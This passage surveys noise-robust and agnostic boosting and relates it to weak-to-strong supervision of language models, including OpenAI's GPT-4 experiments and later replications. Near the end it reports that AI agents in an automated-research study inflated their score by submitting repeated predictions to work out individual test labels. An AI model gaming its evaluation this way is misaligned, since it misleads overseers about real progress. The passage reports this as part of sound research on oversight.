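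Freund tested RobustBoost on Long and Servedio's 21-feature data and on an artificial problem by David Mease and Abraham Wyner. Mease and Wyner's examples have 20 features between 0 and 1 and are positive if the first five add up to at least 2.5. Cheamanunkul and colleagues later tested BrownBoost and RobustBoost on the 21-feature data. The table gives error rates against the true labels, in per cent. The first row is for training examples and the other rows are for test examples.

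| Experiment | Noise | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Long and Servedio's data | 10% | 24.3 | 22.6 | – | 0.9 |
| 2009, Mease and Wyner's data | 10% | 11.5 | 7.1 | – | 4.3 |
| 2009, Mease and Wyner's data | 20% | 15.6 | 11.2 | – | 6.5 |
| 2014, Long and Servedio's data | 10% | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 2014, Long and Servedio's data | 20% | 23 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
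| 2014, Long and Servedio's data | 30% | 24 | 24 | 9 | 12 |

The target margin accounts for part of RobustBoost's success in the first row. RobustBoost's error was 0.9 per cent with θ = 0.2 and 5.5 per cent with θ = 0. On Mease and Wyner's data, its confident predictions were especially reliable. About 90 per cent of the test examples had a score beyond θ, and its error on those was 0.9 per cent at 10 per cent noise and 2.4 per cent at 20 per cent.

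The advantage is smaller on real data. Cheamanunkul and colleagues used satellite images and measured the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With 1,126 training examples and 20 per cent noise, this probability was 0.966 for RobustBoost, 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.946 for AdaBoost. With 4,504 examples and clean labels, it was 0.983 for AdaBoost, 0.977 for BrownBoost and 0.976 for RobustBoost, so giving up on examples made the ranking slightly worse when the labels were clean.

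McDonald and colleagues tested BrownBoost on four real datasets with 20 per cent of the labels changed. Its test error was lower than AdaBoost's on all four, by between 0.8 and 5.7 percentage points. LogitBoost did about as well as BrownBoost overall and clearly better on one dataset, where its error was 24.7 per cent against 28.0. LogitBoost's results may be partly due to early stopping, since it ran for at most 20 rounds and AdaBoost for up to 100.

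### Setting the target error

McDonald and colleagues calculated c from the noise rate, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves. They acknowledge that this would rarely be possible in practice. Freund used trial runs to find the smallest ε at which RobustBoost finished in a reasonable number of rounds. He arrived at 14 or 15 per cent for data with 10 per cent noise, and 25 per cent for data with 20 per cent noise.

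Setting the target ε slightly too low can greatly increase error. Cheamanunkul and colleagues tried targets two percentage points above and below the true noise rate on the 21-feature data. At 20 per cent noise, both algorithms matched the true label of every training example when ε was 22 per cent, but misclassified 34 per cent of them when it was 18 per cent. At 10 per cent noise, a target of 8 per cent led to an error of 40 per cent, well above AdaBoost's usual 23 or 24 per cent on such data.

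With the lower targets, the clock stopped after about a fifth to a quarter of the available time. At that stage, BrownBoost's weight formula still gives the most weight to badly misclassified examples, so the booster never starts to reduce their influence. A target that is much too high also does harm, because the booster then gives too little weight to examples it could have learned.

Cheamanunkul and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slightly whenever the clock stalls. All their results in the table above come from this method. It needs neither clean labels nor a known noise rate, which would matter for a weak supervisor whose accuracy nobody can measure. It assumes that the clock stalls because of noise, but the clock can also stall because the base classifiers are too simple for the task.

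### Hard examples and mislabelled ones

Both designs treat a label as suspect when it differs from the vote. A correct label can also differ from the vote if the example is an exception to the pattern that most of the data follow.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the examples are such exceptions, all correctly labelled. With κ = 0.1, SmoothBoost gives them at most 10 per cent of the weight, the same limit it places on an equal number of corrupted examples. A weak learner with an edge of 0.1 may err on up to 40 per cent of the weight, so it can misclassify every exception in every round and still meet its guarantee. The final classifier can also misclassify them all, because 1 per cent is well within the target error. The exceptions could gain enough weight to force the weak learner to classify some of them correctly only if κ were below 0.025. At that setting, an equal number of randomly mislabelled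 examples could also hold 40 per cent of the weight.

BrownBoost has the same difficulty. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and 1 per cent of the examples are exceptions, a target error of 7 per cent allows it to give up on both groups. Unlike scattered errors, the exceptions may share features from which a classifier could learn them, but the booster can find those features only while the exceptions still have weight.

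An example's history during training can help distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two photographs of harmless moles, one wrongly labelled as melanoma and the other correctly labelled but hard to classify. The network's uncertainty did not reliably separate such cases. During training, however, its predictions persistently contradicted most wrong labels but only sometimes contradicted the labels of hard examples. A margin that builds up over many boosting rounds reflects a similar history, which is a reason to give up on an example only late in training, as BrownBoost does.

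Identifying wrong labels may not improve the classifier. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 of 870,514 apps as possibly mislabeled. Removing suspected apps never improved the model, and removing larger groups did more harm, partly because it also discarded useful information. The test labels came from the same process as the training labels and probably contained the same errors, so the test could have missed a real improvement.

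*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) argues that keeping a wrong label is often worse than dropping a correct one, especially in a large dataset where other examples carry the same information. That is reasonable for common kinds of example, but rare exceptions have few substitutes. To measure the problem, *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) proposes marking the hardest 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the correctly labelled examples in each class and checking whether they are over-represented among the examples a data cleaner wrongly removes. Filters that drop suspect labels before a language model trains on them face the same trade-off between keeping wrong labels and losing correct ones.

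### Scattered and consistent errors in weak supervision

The boosting results suggest that limiting the influence of any one label in weak-to-strong training should help when the supervisor's errors are few and scattered, but fail when they are many and consistent.

The logistic loss used in ordinary fine-tuning already caps each label's influence on the student, at the same maximum as MadaBoost's penalty. A larger change would be to use a loss under which a label's influence starts to fall once the student confidently contradicts it. If the supervisor mislabels 2 per cent of the questions at random, a student that has learned the task will contradict most of those labels, and such a loss would remove most of their influence. It would also reduce the influence of some correct labels on unusual questions.

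Consistent errors reverse the effect. Suppose that a supervisor labels 1,000 answers, including 200 long ones that are all bad. It approves 180 of the long answers because they are long, and correctly rejects the other 20. A student that learns to approve long answers agrees with the 180 wrong labels and contradicts the 20 correct ones. A method with a target error of 2 per cent could then meet its target by giving up on exactly those 20, which are the only correct labels on long answers. A cap on weights would not help either, because the student already fits the wrong labels and they no longer receive much weight.

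The result could be different if pretraining had already taught the student to recognise bad long answers. Its predictions would then disagree with the 180 wrong labels from the start, and it could keep those predictions if it stopped fitting those labels before it learned the supervisor's systematic error. This would require a target error of at least 18 per cent, which would also allow the student to fail to fit 180 correct labels on some other kind of question.

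## Boosting when nothing is assumed about the noise

The boosters described so far have guarantees only if the wrong labels are random, or few, or at least outnumbered by correct ones on every kind of example. A supervisor's systematic errors may meet none of these conditions. Agnostic boosting requires none of them and aims only to match the labels nearly as well as the best classifier in a chosen class. If the class is decision trees with at most ten leaves, and the best of them disagrees with 20 per cent of the labels, the booster aims for a classifier that disagrees with at most slightly more than 20 per cent.

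### What an agnostic weak learner must guarantee

No learner can guarantee an error below ½ when the labels may be random, so the definition of a weak learner has to change. Shai Ben-David, Philip Long and Yishay Mansour posed the problem in 2001 and required the learner's error to be within some β of opt, the lowest error in the class. Dmitry Gavinsky showed how to boost such a learner to an error of about opt/(½ − β), and proved that no booster can guarantee less than half of that. If opt is 10 per cent and β is 0.25, the boosted error can still be about 40 per cent.

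Kalai, Mansour and Verbin, in *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008), avoided this limit by defining weak learning differently. Their weak learner only has to return a classifier with error at most ½ − γ when some classifier in the class has error at most ½ − α. They proved that a modified version of Kalai and Servedio's branching-program booster can boost such a learner to an error of opt + α plus any chosen margin.

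Consider rules that flag every message sent during any of five time windows in the day. A suitable weak learner picks the single window that agrees with the most labels. Suppose the best five-window rule is right on 80 per cent of the labels and flagging nothing is right on 50 per cent. The five windows together add 30 percentage points, an average of 6 each, so the best single window is right on at least 56 per cent of the labels. Kalai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, ignoring sampling error, the figure is 53 per cent.

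A later definition, from Kalai and Kanade, in *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*, uses correlation, which is the share of labels a classifier agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. The weak learner must return a classifier h with

correlation of h ≥ γ × (correlation of the best classifier in the class) − ε₀.

Here γ is a fraction of the best available correlation rather than an edge, and ε₀ is a small allowance for sampling error. The single-window learner meets this definition with γ = 0.1. If the best rule is right on 80 per cent of the labels, its correlation is 0.6, so the weak learner needs a correlation of 0.06, or 53 per cent accuracy. With perfect labels it needs 55 per cent accuracy, and if the labels are coin flips it need not beat chance.

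### Boosting by relabelling

Kalai and Kanade's booster, published in 2009, leaves the weights of the examples alone and deliberately randomises some of their labels. The combined vote H(x) starts at zero. In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. For each example (x, y), it computes w = min(1, exp(−yH(x))). This is MadaBoost's weight, which is 1 if the vote contradicts the label and smaller if the vote agrees.
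2. It keeps the label with probability w and otherwise replaces it with a coin flip.
3. It runs the weak learner on the relabelled data.
4. It compares the resulting classifier with the exact opposite of the current combined classifier, −sign(H). It keeps whichever has the higher correlation with the original labels when each example counts in proportion to w.
5. It adds that classifier to H, multiplied by its weighted correlation.

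After the last round, the algorithm chooses the round whose combined classifier disagreed least with a separate sample of labels.

If the vote favours an example's label by 3, then w is 0.05, and relabelling keeps the label with probability 0.05 + 0.95/2, or about 52 per cent. The new label is then almost random, so the weak learner can learn very little from it. On average, relabelling has the same effect on a classifier's correlation as giving the example a weight of w.

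Relabelling keeps the inputs' original distribution in every round, so the weak learner has to work on only that distribution. Kalai and Kanade used this to give simpler proofs that decision trees and halfspaces can be learned agnostically when the inputs are uniformly distributed. The drawback is that the relabelled data may not follow any rule in the class, even if the original labels did, so the weak learner must cope with arbitrary labels. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) describes an alternative for a fixed input distribution that puts the assumption on the class of target rules instead. Under that assumption, the method needs only one call to the weak learner, whereas the agnostic approach needs a number proportional to 1/γ².

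Because step 4 can take the opposite of the current classifier, the booster can always improve until it is close to the best in the class. Suppose the current classifier agrees with 70 per cent of the labels and the best with 80 per cent, so their correlations are 0.4 and 0.6. The coin flips replace only labels that the current classifier predicts correctly, so they reduce its correlation at least as much as any other classifier's. The gap between the two correlations is therefore still at least 0.2 on the relabelled data. If the best classifier's correlation on that data is at least 0.1, the weak learner must find a useful classifier. Otherwise, the current classifier's correlation is below −0.1, and its opposite is useful.

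Each such round lowers MadaBoost's average penalty over the data by at least a fixed amount. The average starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the booster comes within ε + ε₀/γ of the best correlation after at most 29/(γ²ε²) rounds, or 290,000 when γ and ε are both 0.1.

Kalai and Kanade give two reasons why this does not contradict Long and Servedio's theorem, even though MadaBoost's penalty is a convex potential. First, the opposite classifier depends on the whole vote so far, so the final classifier is not a weighted vote over a fixed set of base classifiers. Second, an agnostic weak learner has to do more than a weak learner for random noise.

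The difference from AdaBoost shows up with 20 per cent random label noise. Once the vote for the true label reaches 1.39 on every example, w is ¼ for the correct labels and 1 for the wrong ones, so the labels after relabelling are as random as coin flips. An agnostic weak learner is not required to find anything in such data, and the booster has already matched the best classifier. AdaBoost goes on fitting wrong labels at that point.

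In practice the changes made little difference. Kalai and Kanade compared their booster with AdaBoost and MadaBoost on eight public datasets, using decision trees with a single test as base classifiers. At 20 per cent noise, its error was within one percentage point of AdaBoost's on seven of them. On the eighth, a set of radar readings, its error was 27.8 per cent and AdaBoost's was 32.0 per cent. These results come from a version that includes each example with both labels, in the proportions that random relabelling would produce on average. The version that actually relabelled examples at random performed much worse.

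### How many labels and how much time

The 2009 booster needs a lot of data. The table shows how this requirement has fallen since then. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the base classifiers, and ε is the excess error allowed over the best classifier in the class.

| Booster | Labels needed | With γ = ε = 0.1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Kanade, 2009 | 1/(γ⁴ε⁴) | 100 million | Polynomial |
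| Ghai and Singh, 2024 | 1/(γ³ε³) | 1 million | Polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh, 2025 | 1/(γ²ε²), plus unlabelled examples | 10,000 | Polynomial |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2025 | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10,000 | Exponential in the number of labels |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2026 | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10,000 | Polynomial in the number of labels, if all else is fixed |

da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, proved that the figure of 1/(γ²ε²) cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. The omitted complexity factor is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a class can label in every possible way. Their proof constructs base classifiers of VC dimension d that are good enough to weakly learn a class of dimension about d/γ². Classical results say that learning a class of dimension D agnostically takes about D/ε² labels, and substituting d/γ²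 for D gives the bound.

Their booster reaches this bound with any agnostic weak learner whose γ exceeds its ε₀. Earlier methods needed an ε₀ that shrinks with the target error. However, the number of times their booster calls the weak learner grows exponentially with the number of labels.

*Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in n, the number of labels. Its algorithm makes at most about n^(m₀+3) calls, where m₀ is the number of examples the weak learner needs. With 1,000 labels and an m₀ of 20, that limit is 10⁶⁹ calls, so the result does not yet give a usable method.

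*Sample-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Unlabeled Data* (Ghai and Singh, 2025) may have the more practical result for a human supervisor, whose labels are expensive. Its booster is efficient and needs as few labels as directly finding the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. It also needs unlabelled examples, about a million on the table's scale according to da Cunha and colleagues.

### Why the weak learner is hard to find

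Agnostic boosting leaves much of the difficulty of learning to the weak learner. Linear programming can find a halfspace that fits all the labels when they are clean. But if a halfspace fits 99 per cent of the labels and nothing is assumed about the rest, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that fits even 51 per cent, unless P = NP. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) reviews a proof of this. An agnostic weak learner with γ = 0.1 and a negligible ε₀ would have to fit about 55 per cent of these labels.

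The same is true if a conjunction (a rule such as "x₁, x₂ and x₅ are all true") fits 99 per cent of the labels. Conjunctions are among the easiest rules to learn from clean data.

These proofs apply to algorithms that must return a halfspace, so a weak learner that returns another kind of classifier might still exist. Finding one would be a major result. Kalai and colleagues note that an efficient agnostic learner for disjunctions, such as "x₁ or x₂ is true", would also learn DNF formulas, which join many conjunctions with "or". Valiant asked for an efficient way to learn DNF formulas in 1984, and the fastest method in Servedio's survey takes more than polynomial time.

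A less efficient weak learner can still be useful. Kalai and colleagues built a weak learner for parity functions, which test whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. It takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time on n bits, only slightly faster than trying every parity function, which takes 2^(O(n)).

These obstacles all concern worst-case data. Nobody has proved that fine-tuning a language model meets the definition of an agnostic weak learner, but a large student may still come close to the near-maximal agreement with its labels that the theorem guarantees.

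### Agreement with the labels and agreement with the truth

The usefulness of that agreement depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20 per cent of questions, the student's hypothesis class includes the true rule, and an agnostic booster gets within three percentage points of the lowest possible disagreement with the supervisor.

If the supervisor's errors are random flips, the true rule disagrees with the fewest labels, 20 per cent, and a rule with true error R disagrees with a fraction 0.2 + 0.6R. The booster's classifier disagrees with at most 23 per cent, so its true error is at most 5 per cent, far below the supervisor's 20 per cent.

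If the errors follow a rule that the student can represent, a copy of the supervisor agrees with every label and is wrong on 20 per cent of questions. The true rule fits the labels poorly because it still disagrees with 20 per cent of them. The theorem that guaranteed a good student under random noise now guarantees a near-copy of the supervisor. The booster's classifier can disagree with the supervisor on at most 3 per cent of questions, so its true error is between 17 and 23 per cent. With a ceiling of 100 per cent accuracy, its PGR is between −0.15 and 0.15.

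For example, suppose Kalai and Kanade's algorithm has found the true rule and votes for it with a strength of 1.39 on every example. Under random noise, the relabelled data would contain nothing more to learn. Under systematic errors, the true rule again has zero correlation with the relabelled data, but the supervisor's rule has a correlation of 0.2 + 0.8 × ¼ = 0.4. A weak learner with γ = 0.1 and a negligible ε₀ must therefore return a classifier with a correlation of at least 0.04. The booster adds this classifier to the vote and begins to move away from the true rule.

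A student can often detect that its labels follow a simple rule exactly. This makes random flips very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a supervisor's systematic errors can also follow a simple rule. For example, a supervisor might approve every answer that cites a source. In one world, citing a source makes an answer acceptable. In another, a fifth of all answers cite sources that do not exist, which makes them unacceptable, but the supervisor never checks. The questions and labels are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm that learns only from them produces the same classifier in both. The two true rules differ on 20 per cent of answers, so this classifier must be wrong on at least 10 per cent in one of the worlds. More labels do not help, and neither does letting the student choose which questions to ask.

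If every question appears only once, any pattern of labels fits some rule, however complicated. Calling the errors random therefore requires assuming that such a complicated rule is implausible.

In the worst case, a student trained on noisy labels makes more errors than one that simply copies its supervisor. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, separates error against the given labels from error against the uncorrupted rule. Choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels is optimal by the first measure, but that classifier can be wrong twice as often as the labels by the second. Suppose that two candidate rules give opposite answers to one question that makes up 40 per cent of the data, and agree on everything else. If the supervisor answers that question correctly half the time and makes no other errors, 20 per cent of all labels are wrong. The labels then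 fit both rules equally well, so the student may pick the wrong rule and be wrong on 40 per cent of the data.

Blanc proves that a student allowed to randomise its answers can bring its error close to 20 per cent in this setting, and that no student can guarantee a lower error, however many labels it has. A student that gives fixed answers can do about as well if no single question makes up a large share of the data. Without further assumptions, the best possible guarantee is that the student will be about as accurate as the supervisor.

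### What this predicts for a student model

Better optimisation and more weak labels should therefore bring a student closer to the truth when the supervisor's errors are random, and closer to the supervisor when they are systematic. This is an inference from the theorems, and it applies to training that continues long enough. A student that stops training early, or that cannot represent the supervisor's mistakes, may do better. OpenAI's experiments measured how much real students imitate their supervisors.

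The theory also suggests that a student learns systematic errors quickly. In the 2026 bound of da Cunha and colleagues, the excess disagreement after n labels is roughly √(opt × d/n) + d/n, where d depends mainly on the base classifiers and the weak learner. If d/n is 0.001, the excess is about 1.5 percentage points with 20 per cent random noise. If the supervisor's labels follow a rule in the class, opt is zero and the excess is only 0.1 points, whether or not the rule is correct.

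Most supervisors probably make both consistent and random errors. Suppose one always fails on a recognisable 5 per cent of questions and errs at random on 15 per cent of the others. Its overall error is about 19 per cent. The classifier that agrees best with the supervisor's labels repeats the consistent failures and gets everything else right, so its error is 5 per cent and its PGR is about 0.74. More labels would bring the student's PGR closer to 0.74 but not above it.

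The student can also end up worse than its supervisor on some kinds of question. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 60 per cent of legal questions, and the student can recognise a legal question but cannot predict which ones the supervisor will get wrong. The student then agrees with the supervisor most often by answering every legal question incorrectly. If the supervisor's error rate were 40 per cent, the student would agree most often by answering them all correctly. More weak labels could therefore improve average accuracy while accuracy on the supervisor's weakest subjects falls to zero.

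## OpenAI's experiment with weak models supervising GPT-4

If a supervisor's errors follow a pattern that the student can represent, the agnostic theorems imply that long enough training makes the student a near-copy of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured how close real language models come to this. Most of their students performed somewhere between the supervisor's level and the level the same student reached when trained on correct labels, and the result depended heavily on the task.

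### The experiment

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and shared the same general architecture and pretraining data. Their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so the largest had used about ten million times as much as the smallest. The team trained them on three kinds of task:

- **Language tasks.** The team turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common.
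- **Chess puzzles.** The model reads the moves of a game so far and has to produce the best next move.
- **Reward modelling.** The model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. Companies use such predictions as the reward when they train assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to actual practice. The data were human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

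For each task, the team followed the three steps of weak-to-strong training. On the language and reward tasks, the supervisor's labels were probabilities, such as "70 per cent yes". Training took only two passes through the data for language tasks, five for chess and one for reward modelling.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student with the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
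| Language | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

The chess result is what one might expect if a student can learn little from a very weak supervisor. The language result is more surprising, because the students furthest ahead of their supervisors recovered the largest share of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues leave open why the reward modelling results were so much worse.

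Noisy test labels are not enough to explain this. People disagree about which response is better, so the "correct" labels for reward modelling contain errors too. If those errors are random, they shrink the measured accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling towards one half by the same factor, and that factor cancels out of the PGR.

### The confidence loss

To discourage the student from copying mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards it for being confident in its own answer:

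L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes", f_w(x) is the weak label, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction, hardened to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, the logistic loss extended to labels that are probabilities. Training with this formula is equivalent to ordinary training on the blended label (1 − α)f_w(x) + αf̂(x).

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20 per cent and the student gives it 90 per cent. With α = 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 20 per cent, but the confidence loss pulls it only as far as 80 per cent, so the student still favours "yes" when its supervisor favours "no".

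AdaBoost does the opposite, giving a label more weight the more strongly the vote contradicts it. When a student favours an answer by 3 units, a contradicting label has about 400 times the influence of an agreeing one under AdaBoost, about 20 times under the logistic loss, and about 4 times under the confidence loss at α = 0.75. At that setting, a student less than 75 per cent confident in its answer becomes more confident even when the label firmly contradicts it. BrownBoost eventually ignores a label that the vote keeps contradicting, whereas the confidence loss replaces most of the label with the student's own answer. These comparisons are inferences. Burns and colleagues relate the confidence loss to self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and to an earlier method for noisy labels.

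Two details keep the student from reinforcing its first guesses. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for hardening a prediction changes with each batch so that exactly half the predictions count as "yes". Otherwise the student could satisfy the second term by confidently giving the same answer to every question.

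This balancing assumes that the share of each answer is known, and is practical only when there are few possible answers. Burns and colleagues got negative results with confidence losses when one class was much rarer than the other. Kalai and Servedio's boosters had a similar limit, since they could not balance the classes once the rarer one fell below the noise rate.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little, or did some harm, on certain datasets where the gap was small or where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

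The confidence loss may fail when the gap between student and supervisor is small because a student that is barely better than its supervisor is wrong in almost half of their disagreements. In those cases, the loss reinforces nearly as many mistakes as correct answers.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In chess, PGR was high when the gap between supervisor and student was small but not when it was large, so Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with several small ones, which they call bootstrapping. The weakest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still, until the final student is trained. Each run used two intermediate models.

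An invented example shows why training through intermediate models might work. Suppose the supervisor solves 20 per cent of puzzles and the largest model could solve 80 per cent. If direct training recovers 5 per cent of that gap, the student solves 23 per cent. If we instead add intermediate models with ceilings of 40 and 60 per cent, and each step recovers 40 per cent of its own gap, the three students solve 28, 41 and 56 per cent. The last has a PGR of about 0.6. The assumption that every step recovers 40 per cent is optimistic, because each new supervisor falls short of its own ceiling, which widens the next gap.

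Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so each student saw as many as in direct training, but the whole chain needed three times as many weakly labelled puzzles. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping produced only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling, where a wider gap between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR.

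Bootstrapping, like boosting, combines several weak steps, but it lacks boosting's way of correcting errors. AdaBoost compares every new classifier with the original labels, whereas each student in a bootstrapping chain is trained only on the previous student's labels. Any mistakes the student reproduces then enter the next student's training data.

A different method worked better for reward modelling. Before training on the weak labels, the team fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without labels showing which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. But some of those responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have had help that a real weak supervisor could not provide.

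### Overfitting to the supervisor

For large gaps on the reward task, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning errors that recurred across examples rather than memorising individual wrong labels. The gradient-boosted trees that Eisenbürger and colleagues tested also learned systematic errors sooner than random ones, though over repeated rounds on the same examples.

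To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues evaluated the student at the point in training when its accuracy on correct labels was highest. PGR at that point was higher than at the end of training, by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. They call this cheating because a real supervisor would have no correct labels. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels is highest is legitimate, but on language tasks it gave a PGR about 10 points lower than the cheating method. A student that has begun to copy its supervisor's mistakes still appears to improve when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

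The confidence loss reduced this problem. For large gaps on language tasks, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Two standard regularisation methods, stronger weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), brought no significant improvement. The boosting results had suggested that a strong L2 penalty protects against random noise, but these supervisors' errors were not random.

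Agreement between student and supervisor is another sign of copying. A perfect student agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 85 per cent of the time, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 15 per cent of questions, which is half of the supervisor's errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases the student then matched the correct labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on.

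Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Agreement between student and supervisor is not enough to establish this, because two models trained on correct labels would also share some errors on questions that are hard for both. A more capable student would share fewer of these errors whether or not it was imitating its supervisor.

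Some of what a student learns from weak labels does not appear in its answers. On a subset of the language tasks, the team used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the student's internal activations. The classifier was 72 per cent accurate on the original pretrained model and 78 per cent accurate on a model that had first trained on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the network. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 per cent.

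### Supervisors with altered errors

Burns and colleagues also made artificial supervisors whose errors they chose, which separates imitation from shared difficulty. In their science-question test, a student could denoise randomly flipped labels but barely improved on a supervisor whose predictions it could reproduce. In another condition, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, removing the random errors and keeping the systematic ones, as the agnostic theory predicts.

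On the language datasets, OpenAI's researchers started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. One version flipped labels at random. Others flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between versions, although all had the same error rate. Students overfitted much faster to errors on the longest questions than to a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

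In the most extreme test, the team made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the last figure varied a lot between tasks. The confidence loss evidently depends on the student making its own predictions before it learns to predict the supervisor's answers.

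### What later experiments found

The basic effect has held up in other model families. EleutherAI's interpretability team used the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also reran the experiment with newer open models, and found larger gains on tasks where the supervisor and student were less similar.

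The confidence loss has helped less outside OpenAI. EleutherAI found that it beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. The team notes that OpenAI also saw little benefit at this scale, so EleutherAI's result does not contradict the large gains with GPT-4. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a PGR of 0.42 without the loss and 0.51 with it when Pythia-1.4B supervised Qwen-7B. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also reports a slight improvement, with α set to only 0.2 because small batches made the extra term unstable.

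Results on mathematics problems depend on the models and the dataset. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that, before its own method is applied, the PGR for Llama 3 models is 7 per cent on GSM8K and 36 per cent on MATH. For Deepseek models, it is 51 per cent on GSM8K and 66 per cent on MATH.

Reward modelling remains difficult. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained Llama and Qwen reward models on one dataset of human preferences and tested them on broadly similar ones. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, one Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the original harmlessness dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. A student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537 per cent on the dataset it was trained on, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different one. A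 PGR this large arises when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor is right 80.0 per cent of the time and the ceiling 80.1 per cent, a student at 81.5 per cent has a PGR of 1,500 per cent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise one with 4 billion parameters. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97.

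One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and uses that estimate to decide how to combine the weak label with the strong model's own prediction. The confidence loss is similar but less selective, because it gives the strong model's prediction the same weight on every example. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to Claude Sonnet 4 and their production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance.

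The 0.97 may also overstate what the agents achieved, because they could submit unlimited predictions for scoring. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and checking whether PGR went up. Part of the improvement was real, since the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. A second method transferred to mathematics but failed on code.

### Differences from human supervision

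Burns and colleagues name two main ways in which their experiment may be easier than the problem it represents. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human text, whereas OpenAI's students had no comparable training in predicting small language models. A student supervised by people might therefore imitate its supervisor more easily, and the test that put the supervisor's answer in the question suggests how harmful that could be.

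The second difference is that the pretraining data already contained human work on similar questions. A model trained on many science discussions may need little help to answer a science question, whereas abilities beyond human level would not appear in human text and could be harder to draw out. The image-recognition experiment partly addresses this concern, because students built on the DINO networks, which learned without labels, still recovered about half of the gap.

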